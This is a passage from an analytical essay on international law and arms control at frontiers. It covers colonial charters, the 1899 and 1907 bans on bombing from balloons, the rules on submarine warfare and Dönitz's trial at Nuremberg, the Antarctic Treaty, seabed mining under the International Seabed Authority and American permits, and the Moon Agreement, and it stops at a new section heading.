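Companies often wrote the rules in European colonies. *Engineering Territory* (Utrata 2023) compares the plans of Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos with the chartered companies through which European states expanded. A charter gave private investors a monopoly and some powers of government, and saved the crown the cost of doing the work itself. The British East India Company began as a small trading firm, but at its height had an army, minted coins and ruled much of India. The Massachusetts Bay Company became a colony whose people eventually rebelled.

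Agents of Leopold II of Belgium got African leaders to sign treaties, misleading many of them about the contents. Leopold used the treaties to persuade European governments to recognise the Congo as a state under his personal rule, and he kept it until an international outcry forced Belgium to take it over. Utrata draws on historians who describe the loophole he used, which let private persons claim to have bought sovereignty and then ask states to recognise it.

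Utrata sees a similar method in space. In 2015 Congress gave American companies property rights in the minerals they extract there, although the Outer Space Treaty bars national appropriation. Musk's company SpaceX has asked customers of its Starlink internet service to accept Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority. The clause binds customers at most, and the United States would still have to license and supervise the company. But it is an early claim, and Utrata points out that colonial ventures could create lasting rights even when they failed. In the early seventeenth century the Highland chief Coinneach Mackenzie bought the remaining shares of a failed colony in the Hebrides and used them to win royal recognition for his family's rule there.

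She also concedes that the comparison is loose, since modern states are far stronger than the monarchies that issued the charters, and SpaceX and Bezos's company Blue Origin have no armies. This difference matters a lot for weapons treaties, because the East India Company could fight wars for years before London heard of them, whereas a rocket company depends on government contracts and launch licences.

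### An empty planet

Advocates of settling Mars often point out that nobody lives there, and Deudney agrees. Utrata quotes his description of space expansion as "colonialism without imperialism and without guilt". She replies that emptiness is partly a matter of definition, because colonisers also took land from people who used it without dividing it into owned plots. This is a serious point about property, but Mars still has no inhabitants whom settlers could shoot or gas.

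The strongest colonial evidence on weapons, the exemptions for expanding bullets and poison gas, therefore does not carry over to a Mars base. Those exemptions mattered because armies were fighting people who had not signed the treaties and could not retaliate. The first residents of a Mars base would have nobody to conquer, and they would be citizens of states that have joined the main weapons treaties.

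Slavery fits this distinction less neatly, because Barbados was uninhabited when the English colonists arrived, and they brought in the people they enslaved. An empty frontier can still create pressure to abandon a restraint if its founders badly need labour and the workers cannot leave. Utrata notes that Musk has proposed letting settlers pay for their passage by working on Mars, which critics compare to indentured service, and that the settlers would depend on his company for air. Still, a ticket to Mars would cost far more than a passage from Africa to Barbados did, and an employer might prefer machines.

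Exemptions could also leave settlers unprotected. An independent settlement that had joined no treaties would be in the same position as the Rif in 1921. Customary law and the Chemical Weapons Convention would now largely protect it from gas, but a government on Earth might be free to use some newer weapon against it if that government's promises covered only other governments on Earth.

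## Early bans on bombing from the air and on submarine attack

Aircraft and submarines extended war into the sky and under the sea, though no one settled in either. Governments set limits on both while they still doubted what the machines could do. These limits applied mainly to wars between industrial states that could strike back, so they are a test of restraint under different conditions from those of the colonial wars.

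### A five-year ban on a useless weapon

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, Russia's delegates proposed a permanent ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by similar means". A sub-commission approved it. Captain Crozier of the United States then asked the full commission to limit the ban to five years. The Russian delegate, Colonel Gilinsky, wanted at least ten but accepted five to make the vote unanimous.

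Balloons in 1899 drifted with the wind. Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a study of the law and its history, found only a few failed attempts to bomb from balloons in more than a century of flight. In 1849 Austrian troops besieging Venice released about 200 small balloons carrying bombs, and by most accounts the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. States lost no military advantage by giving up such a weapon. Crozier argued that a bomb from a drifting balloon would harm bystanders without affecting the battle, whereas a steerable balloon might bring victory and confine the destruction to important points. He opposed a permanent ban on a weapon that nobody had experience of using.

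The ban's five-year limit mattered because engineers were making progress on aircraft. David Schwarz's aluminium airship had flown in Germany in 1897 before it crashed, Count Zeppelin was building his first airship, and the US Army had given the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 for a flying machine that could carry a man. Britain's delegate supported the limit, but according to the magazine Cabinet (2003), Britain was the only European great power that did not sign the declaration.

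Royse concludes that humanitarian feeling had no part in the ban. This probably goes too far, since the Dutch delegate, General den Beer Poortugael, objected to "infernal machines" that seemed to fall from the sky, and small states had good reason to fear them. But the great powers' other votes support Royse. Although Russia often voted with the small states, the great powers rejected limits on rifles, naval guns, gunpowder and high explosives, all of which their forces relied on. Royse's wider claim, that no power has ever voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage, is harder to accept. He counts the expanding bullet as ineffective, yet British soldiers in India valued it and Britain renounced it in 1907.

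### The powers with airships decline to renew

According to the Dutch government's list of parties at Overheid.nl, the ban ended on 4 September 1905, the day before Russia and Japan signed the treaty that ended their war. The ban had applied to both countries during the fighting, but their only balloons could not be steered, so they would have gained little by breaking it.

Belgium proposed renewing the ban at the second Hague conference in 1907. By then, Royse estimates, the French airship *Patrie* could carry 1,000 pounds of bombs and had a radius of action of 140 miles. A New Zealand press report, Papers Past's *Peace Conference*, records an early vote of thirty powers for renewal, five against and nine abstaining. The great powers' positions matched their prospects in the air fairly closely.

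| Power | Air strength in 1907 | Response to renewal |
|---|---|---|
| France | Leading builder of airships, with Germany | Voted against; did not sign |
| Germany | Several types of airship | Agreed only if everyone did, then voted against; did not sign |
| Russia | Behind only France and Germany | Voted against; did not sign |
| Italy | Fourth most active | Voted for it in sub-commission; did not sign |
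| Japan | Almost none | Abstained in the final vote; did not sign |
| Austria-Hungary | Weak | Voted for it and signed, but did not ratify |
| Britain | Weak, with London in range of foreign airships | Ratified |
| United States | Little interest in air power | Ratified |

Russia had proposed the original ban on the grounds that armies already had enough ways of injuring one another. Its delegate now argued that bombs from the air would hardly be more formidable than artillery. Italy's delegates wanted to ban bombing from unmanned or unsteerable balloons but allow it from airships with military crews. Royse attributes this to geography, because balloons might drift into northern Italy but a loaded airship of 1907 could not climb over the Alps.

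Japan's position is the least obvious, because the country had almost no aircraft to protect. Its delegate explained that the great military powers were divided, so Japan would have to keep developing the weapon for use against some states even if it promised others not to use it. A few refusals could therefore lead other states to reject an agreement they would otherwise have accepted.

The British delegate Sir Edward Fry replaced the proposed five-year term with one lasting until the close of a third peace conference. The First World War prevented that conference from meeting, so the declaration is still formally in force, as lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* points out. Togo joined it in 2004, according to UK Parliament's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons*. The declaration has little practical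 effect because, like the bullet declaration, it applies only in wars between its parties.

The airship powers did accept a weaker rule. The conference added the words "by whatever means" to an existing ban on bombarding undefended towns, to cover attacks from the air. These powers could still bomb defended towns, and it was unclear whether a city far behind the front counted as defended.

### Libya, London and the 1923 rules

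On 1 November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire over Libya, Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti threw four small bombs by hand from his aeroplane at enemy positions near Tripoli. They did little damage. The attack did not break any agreement on aircraft, because the 1899 ban had expired, Italy had not signed its successor, and the Ottoman government had signed but not ratified it.

The 1907 declaration did not apply in the First World War either, since Germany and France had not joined it. German airships and aeroplanes raided Britain about a hundred times and killed 1,413 people, by Royse's count. Few of the dead were soldiers or munitions workers. Most raiders came at night and could hardly aim at a particular building. The chief of the German naval staff hoped mainly to exploit the nervousness of Londoners. Germany therefore bombed Britain because its commanders expected to gain from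 it, although the military results were small.

In the winter of 1922–23, a commission of jurists from six countries, chaired by the American judge John Bassett Moore, met at The Hague to write rules for air warfare. The draft forbade bombing to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military objectives, such as troops, depots and arms factories. Away from the land fighting, it forbade attacking even these if a crew could not hit them without indiscriminately bombing civilians. With the bombsights of the time, this would have ruled out most raids on cities. Royse observes that no earlier conference in modern history had tried to restrict a projectile after war had shown it to be effective.

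No government ratified the rules, but they influenced what governments said. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all told President Roosevelt that they would spare civilians from bombing. German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily that month. Britain refrained from raiding German cities until May 1940, but by 1942 it was bombing whole urban areas.

### Submarines and merchant crews

Submarine crews broke a rule of the customary law of naval war that was older than the submarine. The rule allowed a captain to stop, search and capture an enemy merchant ship, but required him to bring the people aboard to safety before sinking it. Surface warships could usually do this because they had room for prisoners and could spare sailors to take a captured ship into port.

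Britain, the strongest naval power, had long seen the danger of underwater attack. In October 1805 the American inventor Robert Fulton blew up a brig with an underwater bomb in front of the prime minister, William Pitt. Earl St Vincent, a British admiral, called Pitt a fool for encouraging a way of fighting "which they who commanded the seas did not want". Victory at Trafalgar six days after the demonstration left Britain with little use for the invention. When Russia proposed banning submarine torpedo boats in 1899, Britain and Germany were willing to agree if everyone did. France, the United States and several smaller states refused, many of them because they saw the boats as a cheap defence. No ban followed, so only the old rule protected merchant crews.

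Whether Germany observed the limits on submarine attack in the First World War depended on what it expected from breaking them. It restricted submarine attacks in 1915 and 1916, when American protests over passenger deaths made war with the United States likely. In December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. Germany lifted the restrictions in February 1917, and the United States entered the war in April.

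Governments restated the rule in Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which required submarines to follow the same law as surface ships. Before sinking a merchant ship, a warship had to put the ship's passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather and the nearness of land or another ship made them safe. The treaty's other main limits expired at the end of 1936, but its parties confirmed this article in a protocol signed that November and invited other states to accept it. Germany was the first to do so, according to *Submarine and place of safety*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*.

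By July 1938, 11 countries had signed the protocol and 37 others had joined it, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1938). The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* lists Iran as joining in January 1939, which brought the total to at least 49. The list includes every major naval power that fought in the Second World War.

A submarine commander who followed the rule had to give up most of his boat's advantages. He had to surface and signal the merchant ship to stop, which gave its crew time to radio their position to nearby aircraft and destroyers. If the ship carried a hidden gun, one hit on the hull could leave the submarine unable to dive. The German boats that did most of the fighting in the Atlantic had crews of about 45 and no space for the people from a large freighter. Towing lifeboats kept a submarine on the surface for hours or days. Citizendium's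 *Karl Doenitz* recounts that in September 1942 a German commander torpedoed a ship carrying Italian prisoners and broadcast an appeal for help with the rescue, and an Allied aircraft attacked his submarine.

The rule did not require commanders to take such risks, because they could let a ship go if they could not secure its crew's safety. But letting ships go would have made submarines nearly useless against merchant shipping, the main target Germany wanted them for.

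On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. Its commander had orders to follow the protocol and said he had mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Germany then relaxed those orders step by step. By December Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, had ordered his crews not to rescue survivors. nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021) describes the order. Britain announced in May 1940 that its forces would sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

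### Dönitz at Nuremberg

After the war the Allies tried Dönitz before the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, obtained written answers from Chester Nimitz, the American admiral who had commanded in the Pacific, and offered them in evidence on 2 July 1946, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center. Nimitz confirmed that American submarines had attacked Japanese merchant ships without warning from the first day of the war with Japan. Kranzbühler argued that the two navies had interpreted the London rules in the same way and that the German campaign was therefore legal.

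The judges did not accept that conclusion. They declined to convict Dönitz over attacks on British merchant ships, because Britain had armed them and used them to report submarines. But they found that he had violated the protocol by ordering his crews to sink neutral ships without warning in zones that Germany had declared closed. They wrote in the judgment, reproduced by the French history site PHDN, that a commander who could not rescue a ship's crew should let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope". Because the British order and Nimitz's answers showed that the Allies had acted similarly, the judges did not base his sentence on breaches of submarine law. He received ten years on other grounds, and the rule remained law after the war.

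### What an expiry date changes

The five-year term made the balloon ban easier for the great powers to accept, but it also meant they would have to decide again when the weapon might have become useful. The ban would then lapse unless governments renewed it, and a few airship powers could make the renewal ineffective by not signing. Under a permanent ban, a government that wanted to leave would have had to give notice and take the blame.

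Making the bans permanent would not have been enough to make states obey them, though. A legal introduction at lagen.nu explains that the submarine rule had no end date, yet navies broke it within three years of the protocol. Because the rule had no end date, the judges at Nuremberg could find a breach, whereas nobody could have charged a bomber crew under the 1899 declaration. The Outer Space Treaty, which states also agreed before they could make full use of space, has no expiry date.

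### Was total war the cause?

Moore wrote that all wars unsettle accepted rules in proportion to their length and intensity. Perhaps governments fighting for survival would have broken any limit that got in their way, with or without aircraft and submarines. There is good evidence for this. In the First World War, the British surface fleet's blockade of Germany contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths, and German warships shelled English coastal towns. Royse adds that London had previously escaped bombardment only because no gun on the Continent could reach it, which would mean that aircraft removed a physical barrier more than a legal one.

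Total war cannot explain the end of the balloon ban, however. France, Germany and Russia rejected renewal in peacetime, seven years before the First World War, and Gavotti dropped his bombs in a limited colonial war. Governments fighting a total war also kept some rules. In the Second World War, fear of retaliation largely kept gas off Europe's battlefields. Desperation gives a government more reason to break a rule only if it expects the breach to help.

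Submarines allow a closer comparison, because the same rule applied to surface ships. Between September and December 1939, the German warship *Admiral Graf Spee* sank nine merchant ships without killing any of their crews. It could outgun any merchant ship and had room for prisoners. During the same months, German submarines were already killing merchant sailors. Some later German surface raiders also opened fire without warning, and a British court convicted one of their captains. Total war thus weakened the rule on the surface too, but it failed sooner underwater, where obeying it was a much greater disadvantage.

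This makes the submarine rule a fairly strong case of restraint reversal. It mostly resembles the need route, because navies could not use submarines effectively against trade while keeping the old limit. The balloon ban is weaker evidence for Deudney. It would probably have lasted if nobody had learned to steer an aircraft, but then it would have restrained almost nothing.

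## Antarctica, the deep seabed and the Moon: rules made before exploitation

From 1959, governments wrote rules for three more places that nobody could yet exploit. Most of these rules had no expiry date, unlike the balloon ban of 1899. They are the best evidence against Deudney's generalisation, because an opening frontier led states to accept limits there that they had not accepted at home. The limits on weapons still hold, but those on mining have a more mixed record.

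### Antarctica without bases or bombs

By the 1950s seven governments claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops at Hope Bay fired over the heads of a British party coming ashore. The Soviet Union made no claim and recognised nobody else's, but it opened stations for the International Geophysical Year, a 1957–58 research programme, and intended to stay. President Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries active on the continent to negotiate, and all twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959.

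Article I of the Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, although soldiers may support research. Article IV sets the territorial dispute aside. *Peaceful Purposes Only*, a New Zealand newspaper report, explained the next day that no government gives up its claim, but none may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force.

*The Antarctic Treaty* also prohibits "any nuclear explosions in Antarctica" and the disposal of radioactive waste there. Argentina pressed for this article, while American diplomats had been willing to allow peaceful explosions. Nuclear powers wanted empty, remote land for test sites. Britain had tested bombs in the Australian desert, and France was about to begin in the Sahara. The ban therefore denied nuclear powers land they could have used, though they had other places to test. It preceded the Partial Test Ban Treaty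 by almost four years.

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets the main parties send observers to any station, at any time, without asking permission. The observers may also inspect ships and aircraft loading or unloading in Antarctica. American observers visited Soviet stations in early 1964, more than twenty years before the Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspection of its missiles. Antarctica contained few secrets, so both governments could open their stations at little risk.

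The arms ban faced a serious test in 1982, when Argentina and Britain went to war over the Falkland Islands. Their forces also fought over South Georgia, and in June British marines retook Southern Thule, an island about 60 kilometres north of the 60th parallel, where the treaty area begins. Neither side fought south of that line, though both claimed much of the same territory there. That month, delegates from both countries attended the same talks in Wellington on Antarctic minerals.

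### The reactor at McMurdo

The Antarctic Treaty does not forbid nuclear power. In 1962 the US Navy started a small reactor at McMurdo Station, the main American base, so that ships could bring less diesel. It produced about 1.8 megawatts of electricity but broke down often, and the Navy shut it down permanently in 1972 over fears of corrosion.

Complying with the ban on waste disposal then became expensive. Over several years the Navy removed the reactor and shipped it to the United States, along with thousands of tonnes of contaminated soil and rock. The drafters had forbidden explosions and waste disposal but not power generation, so the United States could run the reactor without an exception but still had to clean up after it. The Outer Space Treaty has no comparable rule on waste for reactors on the Moon.

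### From a mining convention to a mining ban

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty did not mention minerals, because its negotiators expected the subject to divide them. Rising oil prices in the 1970s made the subject harder to avoid. After six years of talks, the parties adopted a convention in Wellington in 1988 that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. A commission could have opened an area to exploration only by consensus.

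The convention never came into force. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground near an American station and spilled diesel fuel, and in March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled far more oil in Alaska. Australia announced in May that it would not sign, and France soon took the same position. Both claimed territory in Antarctica, and the convention needed every claimant's consent.

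Within about two years, the parties negotiated a replacement, the Madrid Protocol of 1991. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources other than scientific research. States that had begun by planning how to share out a frontier's resources ended up forbidding anyone to extract them, the opposite of what Deudney would predict. The ban was easier to agree on because no company was close to making money there. Ice about two kilometres thick on average covers almost all of the continent, and oil had become cheap again.

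### What can change from 2048

The mining ban does not expire in 2048, although newspapers often report that it does. The parties with voting rights can amend the protocol at any time if they all agree. From 14 January 2048, fifty years after the protocol came into force, any one of them can also demand a conference to review it.

The conference could adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties, but that majority would have to include at least three quarters (20) of the 26 states that had voting rights in 1991. The amendment would take effect only after three quarters of the states with voting rights by then had ratified it, including all 26 of the original group, so any one of the 26 could block it. The parties also cannot lift the mining ban unless binding rules for deciding whether and how to mine are in force.

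The negotiators added a withdrawal clause at the request of the United States. If the conference adopts an amendment that has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving the protocol, and its departure takes effect two years later. A state that wanted to mine would need at least 20 of the original 26 states to vote for an amendment in 2048, and even then could not leave by this route before about 2053. After leaving, it would still be a party to the 1959 treaty, with its bans on weapons and nuclear explosions.

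### Strains in 2025 and 2026

The recent disputes in Antarctica are mostly about fishing and voting. A separate convention of 1980 governs fishing in the surrounding ocean, and its members decide by consensus. In 2024 they failed to renew a rule that spread the catch of krill, a small crustacean that penguins and whales eat, across several areas. In the 2025 season the fleet reached the overall limit of 620,000 tonnes for the first time, and the fishery closed early, in August. That October members again failed to restore the rule, so the next season also opened without it.

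At the Antarctic Treaty's annual meeting in 2025, the parties again could not agree to give Canada voting rights. Russian ships have made seismic surveys of the Antarctic seabed for years, and Russia describes the surveys as science. The protocol allows mineral research, and a research survey can look much like a survey for oil. In its 2026 budget request, the US administration proposed giving up the lease on the *Nathaniel B. Palmer*, the country's only icebreaker built for Antarctic research. Without it, the United States would have less capacity to visit other countries' stations.

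No party has openly challenged the bans on bases, nuclear explosions or mining. The consensus rule makes those bans very hard to repeal, but it also prevents the parties from writing new rules when conditions change.

### Nuclear weapons on the seabed

In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly that new technology would soon open the deep seabed to missiles and mining. He proposed reserving it for peaceful purposes and treating its minerals as the common heritage of mankind. Diplomats negotiated the two parts separately, finishing a treaty on weapons in less than four years and one on minerals in fifteen.

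The Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971 bans placing nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, or structures for launching, testing or storing them on the seabed more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. Soviet negotiators had first proposed banning every military use of the seabed. The United States refused because it had laid lines of underwater microphones to track Soviet submarines. The final treaty does not apply to the microphones or to submarines.

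There is no public evidence that any state has broken the treaty. Parties may observe one another's activities from outside and ask questions, but they have no right to open an installation, so this record is better explained by how little the parties gave up than by inspection. The main nuclear powers already carried missiles in submarines, which can move and hide, whereas a fixed launcher on the ocean floor is hard to repair and easy to destroy once an enemy has found it.

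That calculation could change. Russian newspapers reported in 2013 that the navy was testing Skif, a ballistic missile designed to wait on the seabed for an order to launch. The treaty would allow Russia to keep such a missile under its own coastal waters but not in the open ocean.

### Seabed minerals and the absent United States

Negotiators took longer over minerals because some governments expected to make a great deal of money from them. Potato-sized nodules rich in manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper lie on the Pacific floor, especially in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026), the zone may contain more manganese, nickel and cobalt than all known deposits on land.

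The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its minerals, the common heritage of humankind. No state may claim any part of it, and states must share the financial benefits of mining fairly. The International Seabed Authority awards contracts to companies that a member state sponsors. In the original scheme for nodules, an applicant had to survey enough seabed for two mines and give up half of it. The Authority reserves that half for developing countries and for its own future mining company, the Enterprise.

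President Reagan refused to sign the convention. His government objected to limits on production, rules requiring companies to share their technology, and voting arrangements that gave the United States no assured influence. In 1994 the other governments revised the mining provisions to meet most of these complaints and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. President Clinton signed the revision, but the Senate never approved it. The Authority has kept the offer open. Its members elected Italy to a council seat in July 2026 on the understanding that Italy would give it up if the United States joined, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

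Congress had already passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 as an interim measure until a treaty came into force. The act allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to explore and mine the international seabed. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, and Lockheed Martin still holds two.

### Nauru starts a clock

The Authority has awarded 31 exploration contracts but none for mining, because its members have not finished the rules for mining. Nauru, a Pacific island state, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. In June 2021 Nauru's government invoked the two-year rule, a clause in the 1994 revision that allows a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract to demand that the council finish the rules within two years. If the council misses that deadline,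 it must still consider an application.

The deadline passed in July 2023 without any rules. The Metals Company still planned to apply in June 2025 but turned to American law instead, according to RNZ's *International Seabed Authority launches inquiry into deep sea mining firm* (2025). The company announced the change in March 2025, while the Authority's council was in session. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied that unilateral mining would violate international law.

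### The American order of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14285*, which told NOAA to speed up licences and mining permits for seabed minerals "in areas beyond national jurisdiction". One stated aim was to counter China's influence over these minerals. The order also asked officials to study whether an international benefit-sharing scheme was feasible, so the administration did not entirely dismiss that part of Pardo's idea.

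The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. In January 2026 NOAA let companies combine their applications to explore and to mine, and the subsidiary was the first to do so. In August NOAA published a notice, *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), that this application was complete, and it held a public hearing in October. The firm said in November that it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

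By 18 November, the Congressional Research Service reports, NOAA had received more than ten applications and found those of five companies complete, but had not issued any permit to mine. In May it had certified a second application from The Metals Company's subsidiary, for exploration only. Certification comes before a licence. Conservation groups sued over the certification in September, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says that NOAA withheld documents the public needed to comment.

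Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, but the American claims are already large. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reports that, in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, companies have obtained or applied for American rights over an area about half as large as the one the International Seabed Authority has set aside for mining. Most of the applications came within a year and a half, whereas the Authority has been issuing contracts for 25 years. Some applications overlap with areas under contract from the Authority, and others cover about 80,000 square kilometres of its reserved areas.

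In November 2026 the US government auctioned exploration leases covering 31.5 million acres off American Samoa to a company that bid $6 million, as Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*. The United States has undisputed rights to the seabed there, so the sale does not challenge the Authority's powers. Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026) adds that a federal judge had found that regulators broke wildlife law, but that dispute is about American law.

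### How other governments have responded

No other government is known to unilaterally accept applications to mine the international seabed. At the Authority's meetings in July 2026, members unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive mandate, and some, including France and Spain, said unilateral mining was outside international law. By the end of the session, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause on all deep-sea mining.

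They have found it harder to act together. Members could not agree to ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an opinion on the legal consequences of mining outside the convention. They also did not finish the mining rules. The council will resume talks in March 2027.

The Authority's main leverage over The Metals Company is the contracts held by the company's Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries. In July 2025 the council opened an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations, and both subsidiaries took the Authority to the tribunal in response. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls these the first contested cases to reach the tribunal's seabed chamber. On 18 July 2026 the judges allowed the inquiry to continue but required the Authority to treat the companies fairly. During the same session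 the council extended the Nauruan subsidiary's exploration contract for five years, even though its sister company was seeking American permission to mine some of the same seabed. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) quotes Greenpeace's objection that this set a "dangerous precedent". Several governments said the extension would not limit what the Authority could do after the inquiry.

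### Bypassing a rule the United States never joined

The legal dispute is over whether the common heritage principle binds a state that has not joined the convention. Most governments say it does, because more than 170 parties have accepted it and almost nobody has acted against it. American officials treat seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. But NOAA acknowledged in a 2017 notice that a company's rights under American law "are not secured internationally", so another country's courts could refuse to recognise the company's ownership of the metal.

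The American position predates the 2025 order. ASIL Insights (2025), a series from the American Society of International Law, places the order within an arrangement from the early 1980s, when the United States and several allies passed similar mining laws and agreed to respect one another's licences. The allies later joined the convention, but the United States did not. In terms of the four routes, the United States exempted itself before the rules came into force, and a company from Canada, a party to the convention, is now using an American subsidiary to escape them. This is not fully restraint reversal, because the United States is not abandoning a limit it once accepted. The result could be similar, though, if other governments decide that obeying the Authority only leaves the best sites to American firms.

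Seabed mining is also not a dangerous technology in Deudney's sense. It may do lasting damage to life on the ocean floor, but it is not a weapon, and the Authority's rules were meant to share out mining as much as to limit it. The dispute is relevant here mainly because it involves one of the few frontier regimes that a company has seriously tried to get around. It has not affected the ban on seabed nuclear weapons, which applies to the same ocean floor.

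### The Moon Agreement

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars national appropriation of the Moon but does not specify who owns material extracted there. The 1979 Moon Agreement was meant to settle this. It declares the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind and bars anyone from owning resources "in place". Its parties also promise to set up an international regime for mining once mining is about to become feasible.

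The L5 Society, an American group that wanted to build cities in space, lobbied senators against the Moon Agreement, fearing an authority like the one then under negotiation for the seabed. The United States never signed, and neither Russia nor China, the only other countries to have launched people into orbit on their own rockets, has joined. Only 17 states are now parties, after Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024. Later laws therefore had no effective restraint on lunar mining to reverse, except whatever Article II of the Outer Space Treaty already contained.

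### American law and the Artemis Accords

The 2015 law that gave American companies property rights in space minerals covers only resources obtained in line with US international obligations. It also states that the United States does not, by passing it, claim sovereignty over any celestial body. Congress had used a very similar disclaimer in the seabed mining law of 1980. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed space resource laws since 2015.

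The Artemis Accords of 2020 made this position a joint statement by governments. The accords are political principles, not a treaty, and more than 60 countries have signed them, though China and Russia have not. Signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They also agree to announce "safety zones" around their operations, where others should avoid harmful interference.

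Supporters of this reading can point to the Outer Space Treaty. Article I guarantees the free use of space, and Article II forbids the appropriation of celestial bodies but does not mention material removed from them. Similarly, a crew owns the fish it catches on the high seas, even though nobody owns the seas themselves. Governments have also behaved as if samples could have owners. The United States and the Soviet Union kept the rocks they brought back, and in 1993 Sotheby's sold three tiny Soviet samples in New York for $442,500. The Moon Agreement limits its ban on property to resources "in place", which suggests that they could be owned once removed.

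The opposing case also starts from Article II, which rules out appropriation "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argues that extraction implies ownership or licensing rights and that the treaty's wording allows neither. A private title is worth little unless a government will enforce it, so a government that grants one exercises a power over the resource that Article II may deny it. Under the general law of treaties, later practice can settle what a text means only if it shows that the parties agree, and signatures from one group of countries do not show that. The comparison with fish is also weaker than it looks, because most governments rejected it for seabed nodules, which, like lunar ice, do not renew on any useful timescale.

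The first reading is much more convincing for small quantities than when a company needs to control a particular place. Useful ice on the Moon probably lies in a limited number of shaded craters near the poles, and a safety zone around a mine in one of them could keep everyone else out for decades. That would look a lot like appropriation by use, even if the operator's government had disclaimed ownership of the site. A UN working group is due to propose principles on space resources in 2027, and rules on the size and duration of safety zones would address the problem more directly than further debate about who owns the ice.

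Even if the critics are right, the 2015 law and the Accords erode only the rules on property. Neither loosens the ban on military bases and weapons tests on the Moon.

### Why some of these rules hold

| Rule | Expected gain from breaking it | Ease of inspection | States able to break it | Did the United States join? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic arms ban (1959) | Low | High, with access to every station | A dozen at first, now more | Yes | Holds |
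| Antarctic mining ban (1991) | Low at present | High for mines, low for surveys | Several | Yes | Holds |
| Seabed nuclear weapons ban (1971) | Low, because submarines do the job better | Low | A few nuclear powers | Yes | Holds |
| Seabed mining regime (1982, revised 1994) | Possibly high, but unproven | High, because ships must stay on site | Several | No | Companies are seeking American permits outside it |
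| Moon Agreement (1979) | Speculative | Moderate from orbit, low on the ground | Very few | No | In force for 17 states |

Ease of inspection only partly explains whether these rules hold. The seabed weapons ban has held despite weak inspection. Satellites can watch a mining ship, which has to stay above its site for months, but this does not deter a company that has announced its plans and asked a government for a permit. Inspection helps against secret cheating, but the challenge to the Authority is public.

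The number of capable states doesn't explain why some regimes succeeded and others failed either, since it was small in every case. A small group can agree more easily, but each member can also do more to undermine the agreement by staying out. The seabed regime has more than 170 parties but is still not universal, since the United States has not joined.

American membership matches the outcomes exactly, but it is not an independent cause, because the United States accepted the rules that cost it little and refused those that might have cost its companies money. Expected profit probably explains much of both the membership and the outcomes. The Antarctic mining ban shows that domestic politics can matter too. In 1990, a year before the protocol, Congress forbade Americans to mine in Antarctica. Voters still remembered recent oil spills, and no company was ready to drill.

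Low expected profit also means that some of these rules have hardly been tested. The seabed regime looked secure for most of the 1990s and 2000s, when metals were cheap and few companies were interested in nodules. Its weakness became clear only after demand for battery metals and rivalry with China made nodules attractive again. Antarctic minerals and lunar ice have not yet become as attractive. There is better evidence that the Antarctic arms ban holds, because Argentina and Britain had a reason to break it in 1982 and did not.

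## Nuclear explosives and reactor fuel in space

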